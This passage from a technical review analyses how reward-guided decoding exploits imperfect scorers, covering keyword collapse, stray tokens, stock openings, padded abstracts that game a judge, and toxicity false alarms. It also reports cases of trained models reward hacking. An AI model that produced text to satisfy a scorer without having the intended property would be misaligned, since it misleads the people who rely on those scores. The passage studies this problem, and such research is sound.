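| 3rd | 0.88 → 0.95 | 0.07 | 4.2 | 20 |
| 4th | 0.95 → 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.8 | 20 |
| 5th | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 20 |

The probability scorer raises the keyword's score more than the fixed bonus does at first, but by the fifth keyword it adds almost nothing. The fixed bonus adds the same amount every time. The only limit on it is the low probability the base model gives to repeating the word, and that probability may rise as the repetitions accumulate.

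A very high β can overcome this limit. At β = 200, the fifth keyword's gain of 0.01 still multiplies its odds by nearly 10. The limit also depends on the form of the scorer's output. The log probability keeps the limit because it also levels off as the probability approaches 1. The logit removes it because each keyword adds exactly 1. Scores from reward models trained on comparisons have no ceiling either, although these models may have learned to add less reward for repeated words.

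A probability scorer can also keep favoring keywords if its output falls whenever the text moves away from them. Suppose a neutral word lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.90, while another keyword keeps it at 0.98. The keyword doesn't raise the score, but at β = 20 guidance still multiplies its odds relative to the neutral word by about 5.

### Short-sighted choices

Strong guidance can also lower the final proxy score, as this two-step example shows. A decoder completes "The hotel was" with two more words. The base model assigns equal probability to the two possible first words, and to the two possible second words after each.

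| First word | Its score | Finished sentence | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 0.80 | The hotel was perfect otherwise. | 0.65 |
| perfect | 0.80 | The hotel was perfect once. | 0.40 |
| worth | 0.60 | The hotel was worth revisiting. | 0.95 |
| worth | 0.60 | The hotel was worth avoiding. | 0.05 |

A decoder that always takes the highest score starts with "perfect" and can then reach a final score of at most 0.65. "Worth" scores lower at first but would have led to 0.95. If the decoder samples instead, the average final score rises from 0.51 without guidance to 0.69 at β = 5, then falls to 0.65 at β = 20 because the decoder almost never starts with "worth".

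In the experiments by Khanov and colleagues, the reward also rose and then fell as the weight increased, but they didn't test whether short-sightedness caused the fall. Unreliable prefix scores would produce a decline too, so we can't tell from the curve alone which was the cause.

Replacing the score for each first word with the average score of its endings wouldn't solve the problem in the example. "Perfect" would get 0.525 and "worth" 0.50. The right score depends on the guidance strength, as the counterexample for Controlled Decoding showed. If guidance should favor each finished text in proportion to its base probability times exp(β · r), the exact score for a prefix is

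(1/β) · log E[exp(β · r(finished text))]

where E averages over the base model's endings. This is the value function of Rohatgi and colleagues, rewritten for use with β. When β is close to zero, it is almost the plain average. As β grows, it approaches the score of the best possible ending.

| β | Exact score for "perfect" | Exact score for "worth" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.510 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.598 |
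| 10 | 0.589 | 0.881 |

Turning up β therefore gives a scorer trained to predict averages more influence just as its outputs become less suitable.

In the experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues, short-sighted scoring meant that steps could score well by being correct but useless. A model might restate the problem, for example, without getting closer to the answer. Beam search guided by step correctness averaged 46.0%, slightly below the 47.9% of a single unguided solution. With a predictor of eventual success as the scorer, it averaged 58.7%. But in their sampling method at α = 5, the step scorer alone did better than the success predictor alone, 61.0% to 57.5%.

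*Sampling for Quality* (2026) compared guidance by prefix scores with a version that also tries out continuations to estimate future reward. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the second version scored 9.1, 10.4 and 15.3 percentage points higher with three models. Unlike the first, it also resampled parts of the text it had already written, so looking ahead may not account for the whole gain.

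### Following the scorer's slope

Another family of methods, gradient guidance, calculates how small changes to the scorer's input would affect the score, and moves in the direction that raises it. This suits diffusion language models, which start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over many rounds, in no fixed order. With many positions open at once, there are too many combinations of tokens to score one by one.

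A language model turns every token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, before processing it. Tokens are separate items, but embeddings can change smoothly, so a program can compute the slope of the score with respect to them. Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, describe the basic procedure:

1. The diffusion model gives a probability for every token at each masked position.
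2. For each position, the program averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by these probabilities.
3. The reward model scores the averaged embeddings, and the program computes the slope of that score with respect to the diffusion model's logits.
4. The program changes the logits by a small step uphill. It can repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
5. It draws actual tokens for a few positions and begins the next round.

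The size and number of the uphill steps set the guidance strength. One calculation gives a slope for every token in the vocabulary, so the method doesn't need a list of k candidates. The slope for a token's logit is proportional to its current probability, so one step moves very unlikely tokens only a little, but repeated steps can still raise them.

The averaged embeddings usually correspond to no real token, and the reward model was not trained on such inputs. Suppose an embedding is a single number for temperature, with "cold" at −1, "warm" at 1 and "scalding" at 3. A reward model for descriptions of soup gives "warm" a score of 1 and the other two 0, with a smooth curve in between. If the diffusion model gives "cold" and "scalding" equal probability, the average embedding is 1, the same as "warm", so the reward model gives it a score of 1. The slope there is zero, so guidance stops, even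 though either word the program could draw would score 0.

One remedy is to draw a token, compute the slope at its embedding and apply that slope to the averaged embedding. The reward model then scores only real tokens, but the slope is applied at a different point from where it was computed. In the soup example, if the program draws "cold", the slope points toward higher temperatures. The update therefore shifts probability from "cold" to "scalding", even though "scalding" scores no better.

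Tejaswi and colleagues define two errors for the averaged embedding. The vocabulary error is its distance from the nearest real token, and the approximation error is its distance from the drawn token. Both are usually larger when the diffusion model is uncertain. Their method, EntRGi, mixes the two embeddings, giving more weight to the drawn token where the model is uncertain and more to the average where it is confident. This reduces the approximation error, but the mixture is usually still not a real token. They also assume that a reward model is more reliable the closer its input is to a real token. The soup example is a counterexample, because the average there is exactly the embedding of "warm" and is still misleading.

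Problems also arise when the reward model and the diffusion model use different tokenizers. If the reward model's vocabulary lacks a token, the program gives it an embedding of all zeros, so that token contributes nothing to the slope. In one test, the reward model's vocabulary contained only 45% of the diffusion model's tokens.

### Errors from approximate sampling

Guidance can distort the output even when the reward function is exactly right. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows this for flow and diffusion models, which produce images and other continuous data by gradually refining random noise. The target is the model's own distribution with each output weighted by exp(λ · r), where λ is the guidance strength and r is the reward. Sampling from it exactly requires, at every stage, the average of exp(λ · r) over all the outputs that could still follow. That average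 takes too much computation to calculate exactly, so programs estimate it from a few sampled outputs, often just one.

The proofs begin with a model whose outputs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and a reward that falls with the squared distance from a target point. The reward is correct, since it peaks at the point the user wants. When λ times the model's variance equals 1, exact guidance moves the mean two thirds of the way to the target and reduces the variance to a third of its original value. Guidance based on one sample moves the mean 8% past the target and reduces the variance to 14% of its original value. A user might easily blame the overshoot and the loss of variety on a bad reward model.

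One way to explain the overshoot is that the one-sample estimate averages out to the slope of the expected reward. That push would be right if the model finished on its own, but guidance continues and adds more pushes later. Using more samples helps very slowly, because the shift they can produce grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of samples. Simply lowering λ doesn't recover the right distribution. For a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, it can be recovered by weakening guidance early, when the outcome is still uncertain, and restoring full strength by the end.

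A second failure occurs when the outputs form separate clusters. In one example, two equally likely clusters have different rewards. Because the reward is flat within each cluster, guidance from any finite number of samples picks the better one only half the time, however much better it is. Exact guidance would almost always pick it if the difference in reward were large. Running the process n times and keeping the best result finds the better cluster with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

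Dandapanthula and Boffi also guided an image generator with a reward for blueness. Under ordinary guidance, the fur of a fox in a sweater lost its orange color. When the early guidance was weaker, the fox stayed orange while the sweater and background turned blue. This evidence is less clean than the proofs because it consists of example images and because "blueness" was a poor description of what a user would want.

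Scorer errors can add to the distortion. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) added artificial errors to the scores of intermediate stages in continuous generation but kept the final reward exact. When the errors were large, ordinary guidance still produced the clusters in the wrong proportions.

Dandapanthula and Boffi's proofs cover Gaussian distributions and mixtures of them, and their experiments use points in a plane and images, not text. A token-level decoder can also score each of its k candidates instead of following a gradient. But it too needs an average over all possible continuations, and usually approximates it. So some of the damage at high β may come from the sampling method and would remain even with a perfect reward model for finished texts.

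## Kinds of text that score well without having the property

When strong guidance exploits a scorer, the resulting text depends on which feature the scorer overrates. Published examples include repeated keywords, odd symbols, stock phrases and fluent text that lacks the property. Papers on guided decoding include few examples of failures, so several examples below come from models trained to maximize a score. These show what a scorer can reward, but a guided decoder might not produce the same text because the base model's probabilities constrain it.

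### Repeated keywords

The clearest case is WDEC (weighted decoding), a baseline that Yang and Klein built for comparison with FUDGE. Its scorer is a list of words on a topic, and at every step WDEC adds a fixed bonus to the logit of each listed word. A word gets the bonus regardless of what the surrounding text means or how often the word has already appeared.

On politics, WDEC began a sentence about a tax authority and then wrote "imports" until the text ended. The politics list contains "imports" twice, which may have doubled its bonus. On computers, it wrote "platform" over and over. On the military, it wrote a customer review praising a company's service and staff. "Company", "service" and "staff" also have military meanings, which is probably why the review earned the bonus.

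To choose the size of the bonus, Yang and Klein tried six weights on a list of fantasy words, with 60 samples. In the table, the keyword measure reflects how many of the listed words a text uses. The next column is the number of different words in all the samples divided by the total number of words. The grammar score is a classifier's average probability that a text is grammatical. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and researchers usually take a low value as a sign of fluency.

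| WDEC weight | Keyword measure | Distinct words | Grammar score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 34.5 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 34.9 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 34.7 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.5 |
| 16 | 2.32 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 8.4 |
| 32 | 2.35 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 7.5 |

The collapse happens between weights of 4 and 8. A weight of 4 multiplies a listed word's odds by about 55, and a weight of 8 by about 3,000. At a weight of 32, all 60 samples together contained only a few dozen different words, assuming they were 80 tokens long like those in the main test.

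Yang and Klein chose a weight of 4, the only one that raised keyword use appreciably without destroying variety. This balance didn't hold for other lists. On the seven topics of the main test, the share of distinct words fell to 0.16, compared with 0.35 for the unguided model.

The main test also needed a measure on which a model couldn't score well by reciting the list, so they took the nearest neighbor of each listed word in a standard set of word vectors and counted how many of these unlisted words appeared. WDEC's texts contained 0.14 of them on average, the unguided model's 0.22 and FUDGE's 0.59. WDEC therefore made listed words more common but related words rarer than in the unguided model's texts, as one would expect from exploitation.

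Human raters were more lenient, marking 49% of WDEC's texts as on topic, compared with 16% of unguided texts in a separate comparison. They may have counted a page of the word "platform" as being about computers. But they rated WDEC's texts 2.50 out of 5 for fluency and the unguided texts 4.11. Whether WDEC exploits its scorer therefore depends partly on the intended property. WDEC has some success if mentioning the topic is enough, but it mostly fails if the text should also say something about the topic.

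FUDGE used the same lists without collapsing. Its predictor estimates the probability that each listed word will appear in the rest of the text. The decoder then adds the logarithms of these probabilities, each multiplied by λ/N, where N is the length of the list. On the fantasy list, the share of distinct words stayed between 0.35 and 0.38 as λ rose from 1 to 6.

The two weights are on different scales, however. FUDGE's λ is the number of listed words a text should contain, while WDEC's weight is a bonus added directly to a logit. FUDGE also raises the odds of any one word much less. The space list has 18 words, so at λ = 4 each logarithm is multiplied by 4/18. If the predictor gives "comet" a 5% chance of appearing later, writing it now makes its appearance certain, which multiplies its odds of being the next word by 0.05^(−4/18), or about 1.9. The factor is larger if "comet" also makes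 other listed words more likely, but it is still far below WDEC's 55.

FUDGE's steady variety may therefore come as much from weak guidance as from the learned predictor. On the fantasy list, its keyword measure reached only 0.30, about half of WDEC's at weight 4. The comparison doesn't show how the predictor would behave under guidance as strong as WDEC's at weight 8.

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) found in *Plug and Play Language Models* that gradient guidance can end in the same kind of repetition. Their method, PPLM, adjusts GPT-2's internal activations at each step in the direction that raises the scorer's output. For topics, the score is the logarithm of the total probability of all the words on the topic's list at the next position. They gave the model the opening "The potato" and the science list, and increased the size of the adjustment. The samples remained readable up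 to 0.04. At 0.05, the model wrote one sentence and then repeated "experiment", and at 0.1 the repetition started after a few words. The threshold varies, since other samples collapsed at 0.03.

Dathathri and colleagues wanted a listed word to appear at least once, but their score can reward one at every position. To reduce the mismatch, they made smaller adjustments when listed words were unlikely to come next. They also tried stopping the adjustments after 20 tokens, and two science samples that had collapsed at 0.03 then stayed readable.

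Milder cases can look like normal prose at a glance. A text that began with "The pizza" and was guided toward the topic of space described a restaurant with an "outdoor space space, according to space listings on the space site space.space". The text repeats "space", which is on the topic's word list, but uses it to mean floor area rather than outer space.

Researchers have seen similar padding in training. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that learned to name emotions under a metric that disregards synonyms. The model produced long lists of emotion words, since extra words carried no penalty and might match the right answer. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model received part of its reward for writing critiques similar to those of human reviewers. Late in training, it repeated identical critiques, and its reward for critiques rose while a separate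 reward for the outcome fell.

### Why perplexity misses repetition

An evaluating language model gives each token in a text a probability, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. Garbled text usually has high perplexity because the evaluator can't predict it. But a repeated word is very easy to predict, and *DharmaOCR* (2026) notes that it becomes easier to predict with each repetition.

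Suppose half the tokens in a text are ordinary, with a perplexity of 35, and the other half are repetitions that the evaluator predicts with a probability of 0.9. The text's perplexity is then √(35 × 1/0.9), or about 6.2. Replacing half of a sensible text with one repeated word would therefore make it seem far more fluent. In WDEC's table, perplexity likewise improves from 34.5 to 7.5 while the grammar score falls by half.

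Perplexity can also depend heavily on the model used to measure it. In their main topic test, Yang and Klein used two, GPT and Transformer-XL. The two gave similar figures for unguided text (37.1 and 34.1) and for FUDGE's (40.7 and 42.8). For WDEC's text, perplexity was 33.8 under GPT and about 7,802 under Transformer-XL. The second figure has a standard deviation of nearly 30,000, so a few extreme texts probably account for most of it. Yang and Klein don't explain why the figures differ. GPT is the predecessor of GPT-2, which wrote the texts, and it may share GPT-2's tendency to predict more repetition.

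Perplexity can also miss damage milder than collapse. When Dathathri and colleagues guided GPT-2 toward positive or negative sentiment, human fluency ratings fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5, while perplexity barely changed, from 42.1 to 41.8.

Counting repetitions is a more direct check. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) calculates the share of two-token sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one, does the same for three-token sequences, and reports the larger share. For "platform" written 80 times, the result is about 0.99. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) measures how much of a text its dominant short sequence takes up, which also helps to find where a loop begins. Neither count shows that the scorer caused the repetition, since unguided models repeat themselves too. Testing whether it did requires comparing guided and unguided text from the same prompts.

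### Odd tokens and punctuation

A scorer might also overrate strings of characters that no person would write. Dathathri and colleagues warn that guidance "left unchecked" will quickly produce "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples" as the text becomes improbable. The terms come from image recognition, where researchers found pictures that look like noise to people but are confidently identified by a classifier as some object.

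PPLM counters this in two ways. It adds a penalty for KL divergence from the base model when it computes each adjustment. It then draws the next token from a mixture of the guided and base distributions:

p(v) ∝ p_guided(v)^γ · p_base(v)^(1−γ)

Dathathri and colleagues recommend a γ between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose guidance has made a stray symbol nine times as likely as an ordinary word, although the base model considers the symbol 500,000 times less likely. At γ = 0.9, the symbol is still about twice as likely as the word in the mixture. At γ = 0.8, the word is more than twice as likely as the symbol. So a small change in γ can greatly change how well the mixture protects against such symbols. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020) kept this mixing step when it applied PPLM to dialogue, also to avoid adversarial text.

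However, the samples that Dathathri and colleagues print to illustrate excessive guidance repeat keywords and contain no strange symbols. A closer example comes from training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on their own judgements of their writing inserted stray tokens into stories. In one story, a sentence saying that a reporter "had covered small-town oddities for" continued with two underscores, a plus sign and a hash instead of a length of time or the name of a newspaper. The surrounding sentences were normal.

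Repetition counts would miss a defect like this, and in a long story it would hardly affect perplexity, which averages over all the tokens. It would be easier to find by looking for the least probable token or for characters that don't belong in the text.

There are few documented cases of guided decoders producing text that scores well without having the property. The main one is TESS 2, a diffusion language model that produced strings of dashes under strong guidance. Researchers who deliberately searched for high-scoring gibberish have found much more of it. Token-level guidance limited to the base model's most likely tokens could plausibly produce such text too, but there is little evidence that it does.

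### Stock phrases

A scorer can overrate phrases that are common in highly rated text. The PPLM sentiment classifier was trained on movie reviews, and some of the positive samples it guided read like advertisements or reviews of an unrelated subject. After the opening "The food is awful", the model called a rock musical a masterpiece. After "The country", it announced a painting event with "a dazzling display of stunning outdoor murals". Another sample described a chicken as "wonderfully moist, perfectly delicious, superbly fresh".

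These texts really are positive, so the classifier scored them correctly. They were less relevant to the prompt, but the classifier did not measure relevance. They would count as exploitation only if the intended property included continuing the prompt sensibly.

Dathathri and colleagues also compared human judgements of sentiment with those of an outside classifier, trained on a different set of movie reviews. The table shows the percentage of texts that the human raters and the classifier each labelled as having the intended sentiment. In the "best of several" rows, the guiding classifier also chose among finished samples.

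| Method | Human raters | Outside classifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 19.3 | 52.2 | 32.9 |
| Unguided, best of several | 41.5 | 62.2 | 20.7 |
| Guided | 39.6 | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Guided, best of several | 73.7 | 78.8 | 5.1 |

The gap shrank, so the gain in sentiment at this strength appears to be real. The gap should have grown if guidance had mainly exploited weaknesses that the two classifiers shared. The human figures come from side-by-side comparisons in which raters could also answer "both" or "neither", so changes in the gap matter more than its size. A version of GPT-2 that other researchers had trained for positivity showed the opposite pattern. The outside classifier rated 77.8% of its texts positive, while human raters rated 13.3% positive in the main results and 26.7% in the detailed ones, a gap of at least 51 points.

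A more recent example of stock phrases also comes from training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that its smallest Qwen model began nearly every response with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Many of these responses were truthful, but the researchers suspect that this opening earned a high reward whatever came after it.

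Counting repetition within single texts misses such formulas because each response uses the phrase only once. Comparing responses to many different prompts exposes them, for example by counting how often the same opening recurs. The pooled measure of distinct words in WDEC's table would also fall if every text began the same way.

Token-level guidance could plausibly favor stock openings, because surface cues affect scores most when the prefix is short. Guidance against toxicity might favor bland refusals or disclaimers. But apart from PPLM's generic praise, there are few documented examples of such text from guided decoders.

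### Fluent text that lacks the property

Some text is fluent, varied and free of obvious formulas but still fails to do what the user wanted. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) describes a model trained to write scientific abstracts to a specification. An automatic judge checked separately for the research area, the organism studied, the sample size and other details. The model wrote one short sentence that mentioned them all, and the judge gave it 8 out of 8. A reader who wanted an abstract would have rejected that sentence, as would a simple length check.

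Toxicity is harder to check, because people have to read the text and often disagree. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) made a language model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic by removing toxic documents from its training data, by rejecting toxic outputs, by guiding it with PPLM, and by combining these methods. For each setting, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations, including extra ones with high scores from Perspective API.

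The average human rating of toxicity fell along with the automatic score, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But the ratings and scores disagreed about the texts that Perspective still considered very likely to be toxic, those with scores above 0.75. After the strongest treatments, most of these were false alarms. (For the combination of all three methods, only three texts scored that high.)

Many false alarms involved words for groups of people. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the untreated model's texts that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. This can happen without Perspective becoming less accurate on any given sentence, because as the treatment removes toxic text, the texts that Perspective misjudges make up more of those that still score high.

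Not every treatment reduced agreement between Perspective and the raters. The rank correlation was 0.49 for the untreated model and fell to 0.17 when the strictest training filter was combined with output filtering. It rose to 0.59 with PPLM alone, the only guided decoder tested by itself.

Welbl and colleagues document harmless text with high toxicity scores. They don't report finding much toxic text with low scores, although about 70% of the texts they selected for rating scored below 0.5.

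False alarms can still lead to exploitation. Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly penalizes a harmless sentence about a gay couple, so the decoder writes a harmless sentence about the weather instead. The toxicity score improves, but the text is no less toxic. A reader would find nothing wrong with the sentence about the weather. Readers would have to compare many guided and unguided texts to notice that certain groups of people had disappeared from the guided ones.

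Welbl and colleagues found signs of this in the models trained on filtered data. Filtering made all text harder for the models to predict, but the effect was greater for text about women than for text about men, and greater for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans. That is evidence about training. For filtering at decoding time, they show that measures based on prediction can miss the problem almost entirely. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the average loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by no more than

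−(1/n) · log ε

Suppose a biased filter lets through only one in a hundred million of the texts that mention an actress. The filtered model would almost never mention an actress, but its loss on a 100-token text about one would rise by at most 0.18 per token, which would raise perplexity by only about 20%.

Fluency ratings wouldn't reveal this either. In every setting, people judged 97% to 98% of the continuations comprehensible and about as many grammatical. The PPLM figures leave out the worst failures, because Welbl and colleagues removed highly repetitive samples before the human evaluation.

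There are fewer human checks of stronger token-level guidance. Deng and Raffel relied on automatic measures, and their continuations were at most 20 tokens long. Welbl and colleagues consider that length too short for some judgements of toxicity and note that cutting a word off partway can leave what looks like an insult. They found that human ratings and automatic scores tended to agree better on longer continuations.

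## What happens to the scores as guidance strength rises

In a sweep, researchers run the same prompts at several guidance strengths and plot a score against strength. The conclusions they can draw from the curve depend on whether the score comes from the guiding scorer or an independent measure.

The token-by-token sweeps by Yang and Klein, Deng and Raffel, and Khanov and colleagues date from 2021 to 2024. They used GPT-2 and the first LLaMA models, so their numbers are not a guide to settings for current models. Two sweeps from 2025 and 2026 used newer models, but they applied gradient guidance to diffusion language models.

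### What a perfect scorer would produce

Some features of these curves would appear even if the scorer made no mistakes. For one decoding step from a fixed prefix, differentiating the decoding rule gives two simple results, where the average and variance are over the guided probabilities:

d(average score)/dβ = variance of the score

d(KL divergence)/dβ = β · variance of the score

Variance is never negative, so within a single step the average score can't fall as β rises. In the soup example, the average rises from 0.51 without guidance to 0.59 at β = 1 and 0.78 at β = 5. It then levels off because almost all the probability is on "superb" and little variance remains.

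Dividing the second result by the first shows that each further unit of score adds β nats of KL divergence. A small gain in score therefore adds ten times as much divergence at β = 100 as at β = 10. With any scorer, we should expect gains to shrink and damage to fluency to grow as β rises, so neither is evidence of exploitation.

A fall in the proxy score of finished text is more informative. If a decoder samples its tokens and its prefix scores are exact for the chosen β, the average final score can't fall either, because the same calculation applies to whole responses. A fall therefore means that the prefix scores are wrong for that strength, whether through noise or because they are short-sighted. (A decoder that always takes the top token doesn't have quite this guarantee.)

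### When the guiding reward model also measures

Khanov and colleagues tested a range of values for their weight w on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They had fine-tuned it on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between responses for training helpful and harmless assistants. Their reward model picked the preferred response in 74.58% of validation pairs. ARGS generated up to 128 tokens per response.

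The average reward rose with the guidance weight w up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues report a gain of 19.56% over unguided greedy decoding. Their detailed results for w = 1.5 and k = 10 list average rewards of 5.732 without guidance and 6.872 with it, which works out to a gain of 19.9%.

Neither percentage means much, because the scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would shrink the gain to 7%. The difference of 1.14 points is easier to interpret, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts it to a predicted probability of about 76% that people prefer the higher-scoring response.

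GPT-4 independently judged the LLaMA model's responses, but only at w = 1.5. It rated pairs of responses to 300 prompts and scored the guided response at least as high as the greedy one in 64.33% of them. This figure includes ties, so the guided responses lost about 36% of the comparisons but may have won fewer than half outright. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 76%, which applies to a single pair with the average gap. Because GPT-4 judged only one weight, we can't compare how its ratings and the reward model's scores change as w rises.

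Khanov and colleagues also tested OPT, an older family of models, at w = 2. In one run, they used a reward model with 125 million parameters to guide decoding and one with 350 million to score the output. Reward still improved over greedy decoding, so the gain was not specific to the guiding model. But both reward models were trained on the same dataset and may share its errors.

The coherence score is the similarity between embeddings that represent the meaning of the whole prompt and the whole response. It stayed about the same at guidance weights of 0.5 and 1, then dropped to 0.526 at w = 1.5, compared with 0.544 without guidance. This score mostly captures whether a response stays on the subject, so it wouldn't catch a relevant answer that is false or padded.

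They suggest that the reward falls because a high weight may favor short-term rewards over coherence and alignment. This hypothesis of short-sighted choice fits the curve, whereas exploitation alone would raise the proxy score. Exploitation could still have occurred in some responses while others scored worse on the reward model, but a falling average can't show whether it did.

At high weights, a decoder choosing from 40 candidate tokens (k = 40) should be more likely to find an overrated one than a decoder choosing from 10 (k = 10). Khanov and colleagues found only slight differences between the two settings, so unlikely candidates were probably not the main cause of the decline, although the top ten can contain overrated tokens too.

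They chose w = 1.5 because it gave the highest average reward on validation prompts. This avoids weights so high that the reward model's score falls, but it doesn't prevent exploitation of the reward model. One of their printed examples at this weight has some padding. The user asked what materials to look for in a winter glove, and the unguided model replied by asking what a winter glove was. The guided model recommended leather, then wrote seven consecutive sentences beginning "They are also" and called the gloves durable three times. The guided answer is still more useful. The example may not be typical, since average diversity rose from 0.619 to 0.670, but it shows that an acceptable average can include responses that repeat praise.

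### When a separate classifier measures

Deng and Raffel tested a wider range of strengths and measured toxicity with an outside scorer, the Perspective API. They used RAD to guide GPT-2 Large away from toxicity as it continued 10,000 non-toxic prompts 25 times each. They then took the highest toxicity score among each prompt's 25 continuations and averaged these maxima across all prompts.

With k = 20, this average fell from 0.265 at β = 10 to 0.148 at β = 100 and 0.099 at β = 300. Perplexity under GPT-2 XL rose from 12.54 to 13.7 and then to 19.97. The number of distinct two-token sequences divided by the length of the text was 0.81 at β = 10 and β = 100, and 0.76 at β = 300.

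Most of the reduction in toxicity came by β = 100. Raising β from 10 to 100 lowered toxicity by 0.117 and raised perplexity by 1.2. Raising it from 100 to 300 lowered toxicity by a further 0.049 and raised perplexity by 6.3, about 13 times as much per unit of toxicity removed. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was already 0.5% at β = 100 and fell to 0.1% at 300. The strongest guidance therefore mainly lowered the scores of text that Perspective already scored as non-toxic.

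The outside toxicity score kept improving throughout the range of guidance strengths, so this isn't overoptimization. Perplexity got worse and variety declined moderately, as would also happen with a good scorer at high strength. In WDEC's collapse, by contrast, perplexity improved as the text turned into repeated keywords.

A longer candidate list made the text less predictable without making it less toxic. At β = 300, average maximum toxicity was 0.099 with both k = 20 and k = 50, but perplexity rose from 19.97 at k = 20 to 32.84 at k = 50. We would expect this pattern if the guiding scorer overrated some of the 30 extra candidates. Alternatively, toxicity may have been close to the lowest score that Perspective gives to ordinary text. Deng and Raffel don't report the guiding scorer's own averages, which would help to decide between these explanations because exploitation would raise them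 without a matching change in Perspective's.

They ran the same toxicity scorer on four sizes of LLaMA. For the largest, with 65 billion parameters, the results were as follows:

- At β = 20, average maximum toxicity was 0.288, perplexity 11.30 and two-token variety 0.81.
- At β = 200, the figures were 0.197, 14.58 and 0.79.
- At β = 500, they were 0.133, 28.64 and 0.70.

Deng and Raffel's claim that RAD reduces LLaMA's toxicity without greatly affecting fluency and diversity is fair up to β = 200, but at β = 500 perplexity is two and a half times its value at β = 20. The smaller LLaMA models did about the same as the largest at β = 500, with toxicity between 0.125 and 0.130 and perplexity between 28.6 and 30. GPT-2 Large reached similar toxicity somewhere between β = 100 and 200, with a perplexity below 16. So a larger base model did not noticeably reduce the loss of fluency.

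The unguided LLaMA model had a toxicity of 0.337 and a perplexity of 10.42. It sampled from the smallest set of tokens that together held 90% of the probability, while RAD sampled from the 20 most likely tokens. This difference in sampling may account for part of the change between no guidance and β = 20, so comparisons among the guided runs are more reliable.

For sentiment, Deng and Raffel gave GPT-2 Large 2,500 negative prompts and guided it toward positive continuations. Without guidance, the measuring classifier rated practically none of the continuations positive. At β = 10, with k = 20, it rated 20.0% positive. The share rose to 35.2% at β = 20, 43.9% at 30, 48.4% at 40, 51.2% at 50 and 53.2% at 60. Each increase of 10 in β added less than the one before, falling from 15 points to 2. Over the whole sweep, perplexity roughly doubled, from 12.86 to 25.06, and two-token variety fell from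 0.79 to 0.73.

Sentiment guidance raised perplexity more at β = 60 than toxicity guidance did at β = 300. A setting of β = 60 was severe for the sentiment scorer, even though β = 100 was mild for the toxicity scorer. The sentiment scorer was trained largely on reviews labelled only as positive or negative, so its scores for competing tokens may be further apart.

Lengthening the candidate list from k = 20 to k = 50 helped more here than it had on toxicity. At β = 60, the positive share rose ten points to 63.6%, with a perplexity of 39.23. At β = 30, k = 50 gave 52.3% positive at a perplexity of 25.02, almost the same as k = 20 at β = 60. Raising β and adding candidates therefore both increased the positive share, with a similar rise in perplexity.

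These curves are better evidence about exploitation when the measuring classifiers are more independent of the guide. The sentiment classifier shares some training reviews with the guide, so exploitation may contribute to the rise in its scores.

Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, also released the two million rated comments on which Deng and Raffel trained RAD's toxicity scorer. The two models may therefore have learned similar standards for toxicity and similar false cues, even if they had no training comments in common. If RAD's scorer also falsely flags text about certain groups of people, as Welbl and colleagues found Perspective does, steering away from mentions of those groups would improve both scores.

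FUDGE has a more limited but cleaner check, which counts related words that are not on the topic's list. Yang and Klein ran it at λ = 2, 4 and 8, on seven topics, with 420 texts at each setting. As λ increased, the average number of these words per text rose from 0.49 to 0.59 and then 0.76. Perplexity rose from 38.6 to 40.7 and then 56.5, and the grammar score was 0.79 at the first two settings and 0.74 at λ = 8. Unlike with WDEC, there was no sign of the text filling up with listed words at the expense of related ones.

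In the sample texts for the topic of politics and the opening "The issue focused on", the writing became more political and slightly worse as λ rose. At λ = 2, the model wrote about a complaint against the cable company Comcast. At λ = 4, it wrote about a constitutional court and the integrity of elections. At λ = 8, it wrote about the "power, independence and independence of the federal judiciary" and named the same appeals court twice in one sentence.

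However, even λ = 8 is mild guidance. Under the assumptions of the earlier "comet" example, it would multiply the word's odds by about 3.8, far below WDEC's 55. The FUDGE sweep therefore ends well below the strengths where exploitation would be most likely. Human raters judged its text only at λ = 4.

### When a judge reads the whole response

In *TESS 2*, Tae, Ivison and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of text that keeps a high proxy score after it has stopped making sense. They turned Mistral 7B, an ordinary language model, into a diffusion model and trained it to follow instructions. They guided it with a reward model they had trained from the same Mistral model on human preferences.

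TESS 2 starts with random numbers at every position and revises the whole response, typically over 100 rounds, instead of filling in masked positions one after another. In each round, the program takes one step of gradient guidance with averaged embeddings. It multiplies the slope of the reward by η, the guidance strength, and adds the result to the model's logits. The tokens with the highest logits at each position form the current draft. The program then adds some noise back before the next round.

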